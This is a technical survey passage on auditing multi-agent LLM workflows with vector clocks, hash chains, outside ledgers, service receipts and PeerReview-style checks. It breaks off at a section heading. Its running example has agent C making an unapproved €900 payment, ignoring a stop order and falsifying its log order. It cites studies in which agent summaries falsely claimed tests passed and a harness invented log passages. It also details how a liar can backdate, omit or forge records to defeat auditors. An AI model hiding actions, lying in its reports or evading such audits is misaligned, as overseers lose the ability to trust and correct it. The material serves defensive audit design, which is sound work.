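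For AI agents, the happened-before relation matters most when someone has to decide whether an agent ignored what it was told. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a group of coding agents in which one runs tests and another decides whether to merge a change. The tests pass, and the merging agent is told. A later test fails, but the merging agent approves the change before that result reaches it. A log sorted by sending time lists the failure before the merge, so a reader might conclude that the merging agent ignored it. Under the happened-before relation, the two events are concurrent, so the agent could not have known about the failure. Bollig's software therefore evaluates each decision using only events whose effects had reached the agent that made it.

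### Vector clocks and how a liar sets them

Bollig's software tracks these influences with vector clocks, which Fidge and Mattern invented independently, according to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020). Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the group. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole list to every message. An agent that receives a message also raises each of its other counters to the value in the message, if that is higher. One event happened before another exactly when no counter in the first event's list is higher than the matching counter in the second's and at least one is lower.

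Suppose A approves the payment of €4,200, then notices that one of B's tests failed and tells C to stop. C pays anyway and claims that the payment came first. The table gives the counters in the order A, B, C, starting from the approval.

| Event | True clock | Clock if C lies |
|---|---|---|
| A sends the approval | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| C receives the approval | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| A sends the stop | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
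| C receives the stop | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 3) |
| C pays | (2, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 2) |

With the true clocks, no counter in (2, 0, 0) is higher than the matching counter in (2, 0, 3), so the stop happened before the payment. C only had to swap two of its own events to produce a false clock. With that clock, the stop has the higher counter for A and the payment has the higher counter for C, so the stop and the payment look concurrent.

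Reiter and Gong (1993), in *Preventing denial and forgery of causal relationships in distributed systems*, treat this kind of denial as a security problem, along with its opposite, in which a liar invents an influence. With plain counters, C could do that too, by claiming to have seen a message that A had not yet written. Kleppmann and Howard (2020), in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases*, describe a third trick, in which a liar gives two different messages the same vector clock and sends them to different recipients. The recipients compare clocks, find them equal, and wrongly conclude that they hold the same messages.

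### Linking the agents' chains

Hashes are harder to invent than counters. In the stronger design, each harness keeps its own signed hash chain, every message carries the sender's latest hash, and the receiver includes that hash in its next entry. Misra and Kshemkalyani (2025), in *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality*, write out the rules for such chains. If $a_1$ is A's latest hash before the stop and $c_1$ is C's latest hash after receiving the approval, an honest record looks like this:

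$$\begin{aligned}
a_2 &= H(a_1 \parallel \text{stop}) && \text{A sends the stop, with } a_2 \text{ attached}\\
c_2 &= H(c_1 \parallel a_2 \parallel \text{stop}) && \text{C receives it}\\
c_3 &= H(c_2 \parallel \text{payment}) && \text{C pays}
\end{aligned}$$

A reader who knows $a_2$ can compute $c_2$ from it and then $c_3$. Since nobody can feasibly guess a hash in advance, $a_2$ must have existed before $c_3$, so C's harness recorded the payment after A issued the stop. C also can't claim to have seen a message that A hasn't written yet, because C would need that message's hash.

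The idea of using hashes to prove the order of events across organisations comes from Maniatis and Baker's *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* (2002). In their scheme, services that don't trust each other each keep their own hash chain, or timeline. At chosen steps, a service sends its latest signed hash to all the others. Each recipient checks that the hash extends the last one it received from that service, adds it to its own timeline, and returns a receipt proving that it did so. Both sides can then prove that everything in the sender's timeline up to that step came before everything the recipient recorded after adding the hash. If one service closes down or destroys its records, these proofs survive in the timelines of the others.

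Such proofs place another service's event within an interval. In one example, service A wants to know when step 2 of service B took place. B's last receipt before step 2 shows that the step came after A's step 1, and B's next message shows that it came before A's step 5. A cannot narrow the interval further, and the interval gets longer the less often the two exchange hashes. With up to 1,000 services exchanging hashes every ten minutes, the exchange used only 2 to 8 per cent of the capacity of a server of the time with two 1 GHz processors. Agents can exchange hashes more often with little extra overhead by attaching them to messages they send anyway.

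Linked chains form a graph rather than a single sequence, and some recent systems store that graph directly. In the *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026), each block of a node's history contains the hashes of the blocks it builds on, and concurrent blocks stay unordered. A node that has been offline needs to fetch only the blocks it missed. The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues uses a graph only between logs. When one agent delegates work to another, the entry contains the hash of the event in the requesting agent's log. Within each log, a single writer puts simultaneous tool calls into one sequence, and an optional tag marks the calls that ran together so that readers don't mistake their order for cause and effect. The recorder writes that tag itself, so the tag is only as reliable as the recorder.

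### What proves that C ignored the stop

If C controls its harness, it will not produce the honest record above. It can write the payment first and the receipt of the stop afterwards:

$$c_2' = H(c_1 \parallel \text{payment}), \qquad c_3' = H(c_2' \parallel a_2 \parallel \text{stop}).$$

Every hash is valid, but no path leads from A's stop to the payment any more. C has not proved that the payment came before A issued the stop either, because that would require a path from the payment to the stop, with a hash in A's stop entry that depends on the payment. The two events therefore look concurrent.

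An acknowledgement from C would have prevented this. It would have carried $c_2$ and C's signature, giving A evidence that C's harness recorded the stop directly after the approval, before any payment. C's false chain would then contradict its signed acknowledgement, because the two would show different entries after $c_1$. If C doesn't acknowledge the stop, it can still choose which chain to present until it next sends a message to anyone. That message is the payment request, and C attaches $c_1$ to it as if the stop had not arrived. An honest agent whose slow connection had delayed the stop would have left the same record.

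In *ERA*, Dougal (2026) finds the same problem in group chats that have no central server. An administrator who has just lost their rights can retaliate by removing the person who removed them, and make it look as though the two removals happened at the same time. Dougal points out that the resulting graph is identical to one from a genuine coincidence, so no rule based on the graph alone can treat both cases fairly.

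Misra and Kshemkalyani prove more generally that if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, a single liar can make it impossible to determine reliably whether one event happened before another, even with hashes and signatures. The liar only has to hide the receipt of a message or swap the order of that receipt and a later send, as C did. Knowing who the liar is doesn't help, because the reader still can't tell whether the liar broke a real connection or there never was one. They also prove that an honest participant can detect the order of two events if a chain of messages connects them and passes only through honest participants.

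The firm can create such a chain with the gateway, which carries out C's payments and is honest in this case. After telling C to stop, A also sends $a_2$ to the gateway, which includes it in its next entry, $g_1$. C's payment request arrives afterwards and becomes $g_2$. The path from $a_2$ through $g_1$ to $g_2$ contains none of C's entries. It proves that A issued the stop before the gateway made the payment, so C's claim that the payment came first is false.

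C can still claim that the stop had not reached it. In the original set-up, nobody else could check this, because messages go straight from one harness to another. It would be better to send stops through the gateway and have it refuse C's tool calls, including those to the bank, until C acknowledges them. It would be even simpler for the gateway to reject the payment once it has received the stop, because then there would be no dispute about order to settle.

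### Late entries and rewritten chains

No gateway confirms when most events happened. An agent can hold back an entry for an hour and then submit it with the hashes it had an hour earlier, and the entry will look as if the network delayed it. Regular anchoring also limits this. If every harness sends out its latest hash once a minute, an agent can rearrange only what it has done since its harness last sent one.

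A limit on delivery times helps for a similar reason. *Detecting Causality in the Presence of Byzantine Processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2023) shows that the order of events can be determined despite liars if the system is synchronous, meaning that it has known limits on message delays and on differences in processing speed. If a firm's internal network reliably delivers messages within two seconds, an agent can hardly blame a slow connection for a payment it made five minutes after the stop. But the firm would have to be sure of the two-second limit, and an agent that can flood the network may be able to delay messages beyond it.

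Dougal's remedy is an arbiter that everyone trusts. The arbiter periodically closes an epoch by publishing the latest hashes in its copy of the graph. Any entry not covered by those hashes counts as later, whatever earlier entries it refers to. If the arbiter closes an epoch that contains A's stop but not C's payment, C can no longer move the payment ahead of the stop. An honest entry that arrives late also counts as later, so the firm would be imposing an order that may differ from the real one, which is reasonable for permissions but less so for assigning blame. Entries since the last epoch can still be backdated. As with a log keeper's tree heads, two conflicting signed epochs would prove that the arbiter had cheated.

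An agent that backdates an entry after sending out a later hash leaves a fork in its own chain, which is much stronger evidence. Even so, Dougal, who works for a company that develops software for the Matrix chat network, advises against permanently excluding everyone who produces a fork. Matrix users fork their histories by accident when they restore an old backup, and a harness restarted from a snapshot could do the same. Maniatis and Baker add that a service with two timelines can make the timing of its own events inconclusive but can't change the order of events between honest services.

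### Timestamps as bounds

Trusted timestamps tie log entries to ordinary time. Under RFC 3161, a 2001 internet specification, a time-stamping authority signs an entry's hash together with the current time, much like the service Haber and Stornetta considered. The signed token proves that the entry existed no later than the stated time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about hashes posted to a blockchain, and adds that they don't show exactly when an event happened or that one event caused another.

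To prove that an entry was written after a certain time, the entry must contain something nobody could have known before then. For example, an entry that contains a random token issued at 14:00 must have been written after 14:00. A second token, a timestamp issued for the finished entry, shows that it was written before the time of that timestamp.

To prove that the stop came before the payment, A needs to show the latest time the stop could have happened and the earliest time the payment could have happened. Suppose the stop has a token from 14:02 and C's payment entry has one from 14:05. These tokens don't prove the order, because an entry stamped at 14:05 may have existed since 14:01. But if the gateway's signed confirmation of the payment includes a token from 14:04 that C had to supply with its request, C made the request no earlier than 14:04, which was after the stop. Because tokens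 have limited accuracy, under RFC 3161 two tokens can be ordered only if their times differ by more than their combined margins of error, unless a single authority issued both and guarantees their order.

C can also write an entry at 14:01 for a payment it has not made, have the entry stamped, wait to see whether A objects, and pay at 14:05. The token is genuine and appears to support C's story, but it dates only the entry, not the payment. The same trick works against linked chains if C sends out the hash of the premature entry. It works because, as Kshemkalyani and Misra (2025) explain in *Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant State Observation, Synchronization, and Graph Computation Problems*, a participant can hide or invent any event that takes place entirely within itself. Nothing outside the participant confirms such an event. The bank does confirm a payment, so the firm should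 accept a payment entry only if it includes the bank's transaction reference, which C can't know before the bank has accepted the payment.

### Who decides the order within a batch

A log keeper that signs a tree head once a minute can choose the order of the entries that arrived during that minute. Cross-links limit this choice, since readers will notice if an entry comes before another whose hash it contains, but they provide no such check on concurrent entries. This matters if the firm's software acts on the log's order, for example by letting a stop cancel only the payments that come after it. A keeper that colludes with C would then put the payment before the stop.

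One defence is to prevent the keeper from reading the entries until their order is fixed. Dougal suggests encrypting them for this reason, but encryption fails if C tells the keeper which entry is which. *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering* (Barbaraci and Cachin, 2026) uses concealment against a related attack, in which a participant reads a message while it is still spreading through the network and gets its own response delivered first. No single observer can detect this, because the response contains no link to the original. In the paper's protocol, participants fix a message's position while its content is hidden, then reveal it. The protocol works as long as fewer than a third of the participants lie.

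Another defence is to take the decision away from the keeper and let several participants report the order in which entries reached them. Kelkar, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus* (2020), as an addition to protocols by which participants agree on one log despite liars. The rule they wanted is natural. If a large enough share of the participants received $x$ before $y$, the log should have $x$ before $y$. Unfortunately, it can be impossible to follow. Let $x$ be A's stop, $y$ a test run by B and $z$ C's payment, and suppose that the three agents report these orders:

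| Agent | Reported order |
|---|---|
| A | $x, y, z$ |
| B | $y, z, x$ |
| C | $z, x, y$ |

Suppose three agents log the same three events. Agents A and C record $x$ before $y$, A and B record $y$ before $z$, and B and C record $z$ before $x$. Two of the three agents agree on the order of each pair of events, but the majority orderings form a cycle, so any single sequence must contradict at least one of them. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. Network delays alone can cause it, even when every agent reports honestly.

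Kelkar and colleagues therefore weakened the rule. If enough participants received $x$ before $y$, then $x$ must not appear in a later batch than $y$, but the two may share a batch. Entries that form a circle go into one batch, and the rule requires no particular order among them. A liar can exploit this. Suppose C received the entries in the order $x, y, z$. An honest report from C would produce majorities for $x$ before $y$, $y$ before $z$ and $x$ before $z$, which would place the stop before the payment. By reporting $z, x, y$ instead, C creates the circle and leaves the order of the stop and the payment unresolved. Even honest votes show only the order in which entries arrived, so a reader should rely on cross-links where they exist and use the votes only for entries that no link connects.

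## Finding actions that were never recorded

C's €900 payment never entered the log, so every hash is correct, no sequence number is missing and the entries are in a plausible order. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, proposes a chained log format and warns its users, "Actions that were never recorded leave no trace." To find such an action, an auditor needs a second account of the same events from a source other than C and its harness.

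### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao proves that no amount of cryptography on an agent's own entries can replace this second account. Zhao makes three assumptions. First, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes and signs its own records, and may omit actions but never invents them. Second, independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by other people, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter those records. Third, the auditor follows a fixed rule, which is sound if it never confirms a false claim and never rejects a true one.

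Take the claim that A approved every payment C made that afternoon.

1. In one history, C pays the supplier the €4,200 that A approved and makes no other payment. The claim is true.
2. In another history, C also sends €900 that nobody approved, by a route that no independent writer covers, and its harness writes no entry. The claim is false.
3. Every entry, hash, signature and tree head is the same in both histories, because all of them depend only on what the harness submitted.
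4. An auditor with only these records must therefore reach the same verdict in both. Confirming the claim would be wrong in one history and rejecting it would be wrong in the other, so a sound rule has to leave it undecided.

The same step works for any history in which the claim is true. Adding one unapproved payment and leaving it out of the log makes the claim false but doesn't change the log, so a sound rule can never confirm the claim from these records. Giving tree heads to an outsider doesn't help, because a head covers only the entries that somebody submitted.

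The proof depends on the €900 payment leaving every independent record unchanged, so a remedy can start by making payments change one. If the bank accepts payments only through a gateway that keeps its own record, the two histories leave different records. The auditor can then reject the claim fairly easily, by finding one payment in the gateway's record that has no approval in a complete record of approvals. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to know that no payment could have bypassed the gateway.

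The main result holds even if agents can invent entries, because even more histories then fit the same log. The assumption that they never do matters only when an auditor wants to use an agent's own entries to reject a claim, since those entries might be false. Zhao advises operators to name a second writer for every class of important action and to compare the two records routinely, though nobody has yet tested the method on a real deployment.

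### What agents report about their own work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it did, and many users read nothing else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the harness's logs in 5,115 coding sessions by real developers. On average, a summary referred to 9.4 per cent of the logged actions.

Much of this is because the summaries were short. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so even an honest summary with four claims could cover no more than about 7 per cent of 59 actions. Also, about a third of the claims described outcomes, such as a fixed bug, instead of actions. The figure is therefore weak evidence of concealment, but much better evidence that a summary cannot serve as a log.

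Some summaries did contain false claims. One agent wrote that all tests had passed in a session where it had only searched the test files, not run them. It is unclear how often this happens, because a language model did about half of the matching and agreed with a human checker on only 56 per cent of a sample of 99 claims. The model tended to err in the agents' favour, so the true coverage may be lower than 9.4 per cent.

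Agents that departed from their stated plans also tended to write summaries that matched their plans more closely than their actions. An auditor who compares a summary with the plan could therefore find that they agree even though neither matches what the agent did. This study used the harness's log as ground truth, so it did not count any action missing from that log.

### Recorders outside the agents' control

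*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders at five points that agents can hardly avoid: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to shared memory and delegations. The recorders keep their signing keys in a protected part of the processor and do not act on instructions in the content they record. In the supplier example, only the four tool calls pass through the gateway. This design would add a recorder between the harnesses, and its log would contain no message matching an invented approval from A.

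Each recorder numbers the entries on its channel, links them in a hash chain and regularly publishes a root. If entry 57 arrives right after entry 55, the system can immediately raise an alarm that entry 56 is missing, even if nobody knows what it contained.

This proves completeness only for channels that have a recorder. A payment over an unmonitored connection gets no number, so it leaves no gap. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator to publish a signed list, before the system starts, of the channels it records and the channels it knows it does not record. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that has disappeared from evidence that nobody arranged to collect.

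Numbering has two other weak points. A missing last entry leaves no gap until another entry follows, so a recorder should sign its current count at regular intervals, even when nothing happens. A dishonest recorder can also leave an action out before numbering it. Sardianos and colleagues accept that one organisation cannot solve this alone, because a recorder's lie shows only when it conflicts with another organisation's records. They have not built their design, and nobody knows whether recording at all five points would be practical in a busy system.

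An honest recorder can also lose entries when something breaks. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether each tool call may run. The service writes every decision to a database before answering, and if it can't write, it returns an error instead of a decision. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw introduced faults such as service and database crashes, cut network connections and full disks. Every decision that reached a client had exactly one record.

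For comparison, Shaw let the database confirm each write before it was safely on disk. Across five runs, crashes then erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one per run, and the hash chain still verified every time. In the supplier example, the gateway could let a payment through and then lose the only record of it, even if no one was dishonest.

The service records permissions, not the actions themselves. In the 70 runs, 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second time limit and 287 requests got no answer, although the service had recorded a decision for each. An auditor would be wrong to count a recorded permission as a payment in such cases, so the gateway should also record the bank's response.

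Two settings also matter more than the hash chain. The first is what happens when the service doesn't answer. By default, the call goes ahead and the client only leaves a marker, so an operator has to switch on refusal. The second is where the check happens. In these tests, a library in the agent's own software asked for each decision, so a harness that skipped the library would have left no record. A gateway that holds the only credentials for the bank is much harder to skip. Writing the record before the action also slows the system. On a laptop, one customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second, which is plenty for three agents but perhaps not for a thousand.

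### Comparing two accounts in both directions

An auditor with a second account must compare it with the log in both directions. Anything only in the recorder's account was omitted or deleted from the log, and anything only in the log may be a fabrication. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) gives a strict version for agents that change a fixed set of objects, such as files. The changes between the states before and after the run must match the logged actions one for one, counting repeats. If C paid the supplier €4,200 twice and logged one payment, a comparison that ignored repeats would miss the unlogged payment.

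A before-and-after comparison misses actions that leave no change. It would not show that B read a confidential file, or that an agent altered a setting and changed it back. A recorder that logs actions as they happen captures more of them.

Dai and colleagues built such a recorder. In 28 runs, they made aider write a false log and its own hash chain still verified. Their outside ledger revealed all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented sentences.

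The ledger works because a harness has to call the model and act on the computer. One part of the ledger logs every request to the model and every reply, and another logs every program that starts and every file that changes. A hash chain links the ledger's rows, and a public service time-stamps the latest one. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record passage by passage, in both directions. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to split it into passages, plus a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

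For a larger test, the researchers took records of coding tasks from five harnesses and removed, changed or invented one passage in each.

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 runs | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5 runs, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
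| Two more harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 result is the most convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs. The check for fabricated and changed passages flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for missing passages flagged 15, but correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped the model's tool calls from those records. When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of the wrong run, the software flagged all 199, which shows that the rules were not too lax to raise an alarm.

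The drop from 37 false alarms to one on the DeepSeek runs deserves less weight, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing those records. Most of the 37 occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the model side of the ledger has no copy of it. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was in such an output.

### Readers with only the harness's record

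Three language models and a human panel did much worse without the ledger. Dai and colleagues showed them one record at a time and didn't tell them whether it had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

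Gemini's 85 per cent is less impressive because it also distrusted two in five clean records. The alterations were made so carefully that a strong model could not pick them out even with the original alongside, so readers would probably notice clumsier edits more often.

Omissions were even harder to detect. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether the aider records were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell an omission from an honest record. A stronger reader might notice a break in the conversation that these two missed, but no reader can do better than guess if the record left by an omission could equally be honest.

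The records were still useful for other purposes. In 74 to 91 per cent of runs, the three models could name the software fault the agent had worked on. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words. A confident and correct diagnosis therefore does not show that a reader has checked the record.

### Attacks on the outside ledger

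Dai and colleagues also tested the ledger against an adaptive attacker. They gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it in each of two rounds to insert one invented passage into each of 50 records. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the record, and all passed because the software checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger, the same problem as with the double payment. A stricter check, which matches each passage in the ledger to only one in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacker knew about the change. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

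In another test, the harness gave the model false results too. A small program changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic also showed a pass. The other part of the ledger had recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and it raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. If B's harness changed "one fails" to "all pass" in entry 4, an exit code would reveal the change in the same way.

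The attacker in these tests only added text. It did not look for a way to act without the ledger recording it, which is what an agent hiding a payment would try first. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked the obvious way to do this by making the logging proxy the only network exit, and no other outside connection succeeded.

The larger assumption is that the operator is honest, because whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it. The model provider's copies of the calls offer a partial check. Dai and colleagues retrieved all 708 stored calls from the GPT-5.5 runs and found that they matched the ledger byte for byte. But a provider has no record of what ran on the operator's machines, so an outside auditor who distrusts the operator could confirm what the model wrote but not which commands its harness carried out.

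The experiments also involved only one agent at a time, on tasks of at most seven minutes. With three agents, a message from A reaches C's model as part of a prompt, and the software does not check prompts for invented text because no outside party vouches for them. C's harness could invent an approval from A, put it in the prompt and copy it into the record. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare C's incoming messages with a ledger of what A sent, and nobody in this study tested that.

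### Receipts from the services that agents call

The firm owns the gateway but not the bank. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should write and sign the record. In its protocol, Sello, an agent's access token contains the owner's public encryption key. The token is signed, so the agent can't substitute another key. When C calls the bank, the bank carries out or refuses the request, encrypts a short receipt with the owner's key, signs it and publishes it in a public Merkle-tree log. The owner later searches the log for receipts marked with the token's hash. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge or delete a receipt.

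A receipt includes the kind of action, the outcome and the time, but only hashes of the request and the reply. The owner would learn that C made an extra payment, but not the amount, €900, unless the bank put it in an optional field or someone produced the original request.

Figuera acknowledges that an agent that calls no service produces no receipts, so the owner can't tell whether it was idle or acted elsewhere. C could use a service that issues no receipts, or log in with an employee's credentials so that nothing appears under its own token. One suggested remedy is for certain services to publish a receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent called them. Missing receipts would then show that someone was blocking them, but the owner would still know nothing about calls to other services.

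A service can also collude with the operator by signing false receipts or withholding true ones. Figuera relies on the fact that a real purchase usually involves several services, so a receipt that no other service supports should arouse suspicion. This helps but falls far short of proof. A service can also sign a second receipt for an old event. Owners are supposed to treat receipts as duplicates if every field matches, including the time to the second. This rule could merge two genuine payments if the bank's replies were identical, but a transaction number in each reply would prevent that.

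Even when every service is honest, the operator of the log that stores the receipts may not return them all. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but the operator can supply valid proofs for ten receipts while withholding ten others. Owners can download the entire log and search it, or have services publish to several logs. They could also demand a signed statement that a list is complete up to a given log size, which would at least be evidence against an operator who lied. The current version of Sello provides none of these measures.

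A receipt takes only 467 bytes and about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time on a laptop, not counting network delay. But the protocol signs with Ed25519, one of the schemes in the NSA's recent advisory, and encrypts with the same curve. An owner can have old signatures renewed but can't make a published receipt secret again, so a new deployment should start with post-quantum encryption.

No service issues these receipts yet, as Figuera concedes, and services have little reason to start. The firm doesn't have to wait for receipts to check payments, because its bank statement already lists them and neither the agents nor the gateway can alter it. Comparing the statement with the log every day would find the €900 without any new protocol.

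### Signed acknowledgements between agents

Messages between agents don't pass through a bank or, in the supplier example, through a gateway. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) solved much of this problem for ordinary networked computers by making each participant commit to a log entry when it sends a message. Every participant keeps its own hash chain. Before sending a message, A's harness logs it, signs the new entry's number and hash, and attaches the signature to the message. The recipient discards the message if the signature is missing or invalid. Otherwise it logs the message and returns a signed acknowledgement with a hash from its own chain. Each side then has proof that the other has an entry for the message.

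If the gateway followed this protocol, C could not pay €900 without first signing a log entry for the payment. C could still delete the entry later, but an auditor could detect the deletion because the shortened log would not match the signed hash held by the gateway.

The signed hashes are useful only if somebody compares them, so each participant has a group of checkers. Everyone who receives a signed hash passes it on to the sender's checkers, who ask the sender for the log entries between the hashes and test whether all the hashes belong to a single chain. The checkers then replay the log by starting a reference copy of the participant's software from a saved state, feeding it the recorded inputs and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones.

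PeerReview exposes a participant as faulty only on proof that any third party can verify, such as a signed hash that matches no entry. It merely suspects a participant that fails to acknowledge a message or answer a checker, and the suspicion ends as soon as the participant responds, because a slow connection looks the same as a refusal. Until then, honest participants can refuse to deal with the suspect, so C could not benefit for long from ignoring A's messages.

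Haeberlen and colleagues prove that any fault that affects an honest participant eventually leads to the exposure or lasting suspicion of someone involved in it, and that no honest participant is ever exposed. The proof needs six conditions:

- The software is deterministic.
- Messages between honest participants eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- The hash function is secure.
- Each participant has a signing key that nobody else can use.
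- The checkers have a reference copy of the software.
- Either the participant itself or at least one of its checkers is honest.

Messages that pass only between dishonest participants can stay hidden. The protocol also cannot verify information from outside the network. For example, a faulty weather station can report a gale on a calm day without breaking any of the protocol's rules.

The signatures raised the average time for an empty request to a file server from 78 microseconds to about 1.6 milliseconds, which hardly matters for agents that wait seconds for a model's reply. Checking slowed the servers more. With two checkers for each server, capacity fell to about a third, although the servers could put off the checks until a quieter time. In an email network with five checkers per participant, traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. When three servers denied holding a stored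 message, the protocol exposed each one after its first false answer.

### Why replay fits language models poorly

Replay works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Ordinary programs can usually meet this condition by logging the few things that vary, such as the time or the starting value of a random-number generator, but language models often can't. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). A checker that treated every mismatch as proof of a fault would have wrongly flagged this model.

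The variation arises because servers process several users' requests in one batch. Batch size changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this first reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5 per cent, and later work on the serving software SGLang cut the loss to about 34 per cent. *Detent* (2026) describes a way to do it at close to normal speed.

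Cost is therefore becoming a weaker objection for firms that run their own models. But they would need to keep the same processors and software until any dispute was over, because even reproducible results change with the hardware or software version. When the systems differ, *DiFR* (2025) expects checkers to rely on statistical tests that allow for small numerical differences. Customers using a hosted model can't control how requests are batched or which version runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore logs the model's replies so that the surrounding software can be rerun exactly. It also measures how often a replay leads to the same action, instead of assuming that it will. Sardianos and colleagues go further and would draw no conclusion about causes if the provider may have changed the model without notice.

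A deeper problem is that PeerReview compares a participant with software that defines correct behaviour, and no such reference exists for an agent's judgement. Faster hardware won't solve this. Using another copy of the same model as the reference wouldn't expose a lie, because if C's model lied about the €900, a perfect replay would reproduce the lie. The replay would confirm that the model wrote it, without showing that anything was wrong.

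Replay suits the harness much better, because a harness is ordinary software. A clean copy of aider, given the model's replies from an outside ledger, would record them without the sentences that the altered copy invented, so comparing the two records would reveal those sentences. The same comparison would not detect SWE-agent's missing replies, because the released version drops them and the reference copy would too.

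### Estimating how many actions are missing

Sometimes no recorder sees everything, and the firm has only several incomplete logs. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, borrows a method that ecologists use to count animals. If two logs miss actions independently, their overlap indicates how much both have missed:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of actions in each log and $m$ is the number in both. Suppose one log has 80 actions, another has 60, and 48 appear in both. The estimated total is 100. The logs contain 92 different actions between them, so about eight are in neither.

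In the main test, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro repeatedly killed and restarted the software that collected the logs. The estimate's 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding 23 runs that failed integrity checks. Counting those 23 as failures gives 269 of 300, just under the target of 90 per cent. The method also needed a record of the system's final state, such as its database and outgoing mail. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

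A numbered gateway gives narrower estimates than the overlap method when every action passes through it and losses are independent, but it is far less reliable when actions bypass it. In a simulation where 5 per cent of actions did so, the gateway's count gave a correct interval in 0.2 per cent of trials, compared with 92.6 per cent for the overlap method.

The overlap method fails without warning when the chance of losing a record depends on the action. Theodoro simulated logs that lost a fifth more of the actions that leave no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number in only 18.7 per cent of trials, yet it was barely wider than before. An agent that hides actions creates this kind of loss because it chooses which ones to keep out of the logs. The method is therefore suited to accidental gaps. Even there, an estimate of eight missing actions doesn't show whether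 any of them was a payment.

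## Detecting a log that shows different readers different histories

A consistency proof compares a log with its own past, so a log keeper that maintains two logs can pass the check on both. Suppose that the agents use the shared log to pass on decisions, and that C looks there for a withdrawn approval before it pays. After entry 6, A notices the failed test and submits an entry withdrawing its approval. At about the same time, B submits an entry for another test run. The keeper wants the payment to go through, so it builds two trees of seven entries. The first six entries are the same in both. The seventh is A's withdrawal in the tree for A, and B's test run in the tree for C:

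$$\begin{aligned}
\text{root}_7^{A} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{1-4} \parallel H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{5-6} \parallel h_{\text{withdrawal}}))\\
\text{root}_7^{C} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{1-4} \parallel H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{5-6} \parallel h_{\text{test run}}))
\end{aligned}$$

The keeper signs both roots. When A asks for proof that its withdrawal is in the log, the keeper sends a valid inclusion proof. When C asks whether the new tree extends the one it saw after entry 6, the keeper sends a valid consistency proof. C reads all seven entries, finds an approval and no withdrawal, and pays. The keeper doesn't need any agent's key, because both seventh entries are genuine.

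Neither agent can detect the split view alone, because each has heads and proofs from only one history, and that history is internally consistent. To maintain the split view, the keeper has to keep the two agents on separate histories, for example by adding C's payment to one tree and leaving it out of the other.

### Two signed heads as proof

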